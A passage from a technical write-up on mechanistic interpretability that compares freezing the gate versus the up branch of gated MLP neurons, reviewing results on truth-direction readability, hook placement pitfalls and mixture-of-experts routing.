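5. Restore g and do the same with z_u.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to pairs of the earlier states A, B and C. Each entry is the second state's score minus the first's.

| Pair | Nothing frozen | Gate frozen | Up branch frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
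| A and B | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 |
| A and C | −2.55 | −2.55 | 0 |
| B and C | +0.20 | −1.22 | +1.42 |

These numbers match the exact split of a difference between two inputs. Freezing the gate at the pair's mean leaves the up branch's credit, and freezing the up branch at its mean leaves the gate's. Freezing a branch can therefore make a difference larger, as it does for B and C. In a whole network, freezing also captures how the altered write affects later layers, which the split leaves out.

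### Why the pair's mean and not zero

Zeroing one branch cannot separate its effect from the other's, because zeroing either one removes the same write. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* that multiplying g or z_u by any other constant has the same problem.

Two studies of neurons linked to emotion, *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) and *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), set selected gate values to zero or multiply them by a constant. Making the same edits to z_u would have had identical effects, so these experiments can show that the neurons matter but not that their gates in particular do.

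Zero is also an arbitrary reference, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads, divides a head's output into its average and its deviation on the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the deviation. Using the mean over a matched pair of inputs removes even less, only what differs between the two.

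*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses the pair's mean for this reason. The mean lies between two real activations from nearly identical inputs, so it should be close to values the model ordinarily produces. States A and B are too far apart for this to hold. Their mean gate value is 0.84, which gives a score of 1.27 on both inputs, and the real neuron might never produce such a half-open state.

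The two freezes also serve as controls for each other. They use the same pairs, layers and token, so if any replacement at all disrupted the model's output, we would expect both freezes to show it, and only a difference between their results is evidence about a particular branch.

This control is imperfect because z_u may differ more between the two inputs than g does, and freezing z_u would then be the larger change. Du and colleagues compare their replacements with random ones of the same size. For freezing, we could add random vectors as large as the change each freeze makes to the product g × z_u.

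Du and colleagues also describe a false positive that affects paired tests. Suppose a model scores steps in a solution, giving +2 to a wrong step and −2 to a correct one. An intervention that damages the model's ability to distinguish them might move both scores to 0. Each score would then be closer to the other's original value, as if the intervention had transferred information about correctness. A freeze that shrinks the difference between two outputs may likewise have only destroyed information.

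### Reading truth from the residual stream

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, asked why language models represent the truth of a sentence less clearly after their middle layers. He compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." His main tests used 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives.

At each layer, he took the residual stream at the final full stop and subtracted the false sentence's vector from the true one's. The truth direction is the direction that captures most of these differences. He fitted it on some pairs and measured readability on others as an AUC, the probability that a random true sentence lies further along this direction than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

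Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, so the two vectors differ just because the words do. The average AUC across six models in the embeddings, before the first layer, was 0.5 with the full stop and 0.534 without it.

Readability peaks in the middle layers and then falls. In Llama-3.2-1B, it dropped from 0.691 at the peak to 0.551 three layers later. Removing the MLPs' writes in those three layers raised the final value to 0.744, while removing the attention layers' writes lowered it to 0.531. Removing the MLPs' writes raised readability in all nine models tested this way, so the next question was which branch inside the MLPs caused the drop.

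He first applied the exact split to the difference between a true and a false sentence, with the truth direction as the target t. The two terms added up to the difference with a relative error below one in ten million. He reports that the split and the freezes agree. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because freezing one branch in a single block leaves exactly the other branch's term. The freezes also measure the combined effect of three layers, including how attention and later MLPs respond.

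### What freezing recovered

Vicidomini froze each branch over the same three layers in seven models, refitting the truth direction each time. The last two columns show the change in AUC relative to the normal run.

| Model | AUC before the three layers | AUC after them | Gate frozen | Up branch frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | +0.008 | +0.064 |
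| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.616 | 0.555 | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.715 | 0.765 | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | +0.113 | +0.103 |

Freezing either branch raised readability in every model. In six of them, freezing the up branch helped two to eight times as much as freezing the gate. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, freezing the up branch recovered 0.123 of the 0.140 lost in readability, while freezing the gate recovered 0.028.

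Vicidomini writes in his summary that the up branch recovers more in every model, but in TinyLlama the gate recovered slightly more. After presenting his results, he acknowledges that the gate matters in TinyLlama, and adds that this is a single model with the same architecture as Llama, differing only in its training data. Architecture is therefore an unlikely cause, but that doesn't explain the result. As Vicidomini mentions elsewhere, the training methods also differed. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning a larger model and training the pruned model on larger models' predictions, whereas TinyLlama was trained from scratch.

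He puts the sampling error of a single AUC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs, so the gap of 0.010 between TinyLlama's two freezes is best treated as a tie. But its gate effect of 0.113 is about five times the sampling error, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Removing the MLPs' writes raised TinyLlama's AUC by 0.211, about twice as much as either freeze. That would fit two branches that each cause about half of the loss, but it is only a rough indication because changes in AUC need not add up.

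The Gemma row also needs caution because it shows readability rising over the three layers after its supposed peak. Vicidomini also gives that peak as 0.777 elsewhere, not 0.715. If the row is right, Gemma lost no readability over these layers, so neither branch could have caused a loss.

### Loss of readability and filtering

Freezing a branch can raise the AUC because the branch had been writing against the truth direction, or because it had added differences unrelated to truth that made the two groups of sentences overlap more. A higher AUC alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

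In another experiment, Vicidomini removed only the part of an MLP's write that lay along the truth direction, one block at a time. Readability recovered in 17 of 18 cases, but by only 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. He concludes that writing against the truth direction does reduce readability, but not enough to account for most of the decline.

Removing the rest of the write and keeping only the part along the truth direction lowered later readability by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models, presumably because later layers use some of what was removed. The up branch thus seems to carry most of the change that makes truth harder to read in these models, but "suppressing truth" would be a poor description of what it does.

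The results also don't rule out filtering by the gate. The sentences in a matched pair differ in one word, so a gate that responds to something they share has the same value on both. If a gate opens for statements of fact and stays shut for questions, for example, freezing it at the pair's mean would change nothing, even though the gate determines whether the neuron writes at all. Testing such a gate requires a different kind of pair, such as a statement and a question about the same fact.

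The scope is also narrow. The models have at most about 3 billion parameters and correctly completed only 31% to 42% of the sampled CounterFact facts. Vicidomini froze the branches only at the final full stop, so attention could still bring in differences from earlier tokens, where both branches ran normally.

### Attempts on other behaviours

Other recent experiments on gated blocks separate the branches less clearly. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studies how models refuse harmful requests. Copying MLP outputs from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one generally increased the evidence for refusal, and copying in the other direction decreased it. The experiment replaces the whole MLP's output, so the change could have come through either branch.

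*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages the gate, up and down matrices of Gemma-3-1B-IT separately to see what language errors result. At full severity, the gate and up conditions must be identical, because zeroing either matrix makes the product of the two branches zero. At partial severity they differ, but damaging W_gate changes how the gate responds to every input rather than holding its value constant across a pair of inputs.

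Xu and colleagues come closer in their work on improving tool use. One of their interventions removes some coordinates from the gate projection's input but leaves the up-projection's input intact. Unlike a shared multiplier on g or z_u, this can affect the two branches differently. However, they do not establish the causal mechanism, and better tool calls would not show which branch had filtered a neuron.

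Studies that use the branches only to select neurons don't settle the question either. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) finds, as Szatkowski and colleagues did, that models tolerate removing neurons with small up values better than removing neurons with small gate values. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) used each branch to measure neuron activity for detecting factual errors. The gate gave the better signal in a Mistral and a Qwen model and the up branch in a Llama model, but the differences were small.

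### Where to place the hook

The hook that freezes the gate has to come after the activation function. Vicidomini reports that freezing the gate before the activation function reversed the sign of his result. This happened because the SiLU of the average of two values is not the average of their SiLUs.

| Freezing the gate for the pair A and B | Gate value on both inputs | Score on both inputs |
|---|---|---|
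| After SiLU, at the mean of 1.76 and −0.07 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Before SiLU, with z_g at the mean of 2 and −4 | −0.27 | −0.40 |

Both versions make the gate equal on the two inputs, but the incorrect one also reverses what the neuron writes. The error is tiny when the two pre-activations are close. For values of 2 and 1.8, the two versions' gate values differ by about 0.0003. The reversal Vicidomini observed therefore suggests that some neurons' gates differed a lot between the sentences, or that many small errors added up over three layers.

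The position of the hook on the up branch usually makes no difference because the branch is linear, but some newer blocks apply a nonlinearity to it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in the style of Kimi K3 that limits the size of z_u by replacing it with 25 × tanh(z_u/25). If z_u is 30 on one input and 10 on the other, averaging after this step gives 15.2, while averaging before it gives 16.6. Hook position also matters in the clamped blocks of gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4. The safe place for the hook in any model is immediately before the multiplication.

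### Fused matrices, misleading names and extra normalization

Some software stores W_gate and W_up as one fused matrix and splits its output, either down the middle or by taking alternate entries. Splitting it wrongly swaps or mixes the branches, often without an error message. The split can be checked by computing SiLU(z_g) × z_u from the recorded values and comparing it with the down-projection's input. In a standard SwiGLU block, the two should match apart from rounding.

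Xu and colleagues found that two sets of earlier runs had misleading labels. Runs whose label suggested an edit to only the gate's input had edited the input shared by both branches, and runs whose label suggested an edit to the shared input had edited only the up branch's input. They corrected the names and measured the gate-only version again.

The term "neuron activation" is also ambiguous. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines it as the gate value g alone, although it usually means the product g × z_u. An experiment that freezes "the activation" may therefore freeze one branch or both.

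Gemma-2 applies an extra normalization step to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. When Vicidomini recorded the MLP's writes at the usual place, before this step, they didn't add up to the actual change in the stream, with a typical error of 94%. Moving the hook to the output of the extra step reduced the error to less than one in ten million. Module names don't reliably identify the right step, since post_attention_layernorm normalizes the attention layer's output in Gemma-2 but the MLP's input in Llama and Qwen.

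Freezing one branch still works in Gemma-2, because it happens inside the MLP. But Gemma-2 then divides the MLP's whole output by its root mean square, so the freeze also rescales every other neuron's contribution. Vicidomini's exact split for Gemma-2 therefore includes a third term for the change in scale, since the gate and up terms alone no longer add up to the total.

Limited numerical precision can cause a similar failure. Subtracting two large residual vectors to recover one block's small write magnifies rounding errors, so in low-precision arithmetic the check that the parts add up can fail even when the hooks are right. Vicidomini used 32-bit numbers for this reason.

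### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, the two inputs in a pair may not use the same neurons. If the router sends one input to expert 5 and the other to expert 9, there is no common g or z_u to average.

Ending both inputs with the same token does not prevent this. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the word "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central". At the first routing step, only 14% of the experts chosen in either context were chosen in both. Those contexts differ much more than two versions of one sentence do, so closely matched pairs would probably share more experts.

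Vicidomini did not attempt the freezes in two Granite models with routed experts. Before running these models, he predicted that their MLPs would oppose the truth direction near the peak, as the MLPs in his other models did. In the larger Granite model, the MLP supported the truth direction instead, while attention behaved as it did elsewhere. He suspects that paired sentences reached different experts, but he did not measure how many experts they shared.

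We could avoid the problem by keeping only pairs that use the same experts, though this may leave an unusual set of sentences. We could also assign the experts by hand. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) does this to study how replacing experts affects a model, and lets the model recompute the weights of the chosen experts by its normal rule. For freezing, we could run both inputs through the experts chosen for the first, then repeat the test with those chosen for the second. If the results differed, the answer would depend on the routing.

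Sharing experts is still not enough, because the router also gives each expert a weight r, which can differ between the inputs. A neuron's write then depends on three factors, and the difference between the two inputs becomes

Δ(r × g × z_u) = Δr × mean(g) × mean(z_u) + mean(r) × Δg × mean(z_u) + mean(r) × mean(g) × Δz_u + (Δr × Δg × Δz_u)/4

The last term cannot be attributed to any single factor. Holding r fixed for both inputs removes that term and the router's own term, leaving the two-branch split multiplied by r. The result describes the branches under that routing and excludes any filtering by the router.

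The router's effect can be large. Du and colleagues copied router scores between correct and incorrect solution steps in nine mixture-of-experts models. Doing this in every routed layer changed all nine models' judgments. But when the scores came from another problem, whether they came from a correct or an incorrect step clearly mattered in only one model. So different routing can change an output without carrying the property that the pair was meant to isolate.

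Testing a single expert may also miss much of the effect. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) disrupted factual prompts with noise, then restored parts of the undisturbed run while keeping the routing fixed. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring a single expert produced 51% of the recovery from restoring the whole block. In Mixtral 8x7B, the expert they selected helped less than the other active experts in the same layer, and the effect depended on which pair of experts the router chose. A freeze in a mixture of experts should therefore cover all the active experts before narrowing to one.
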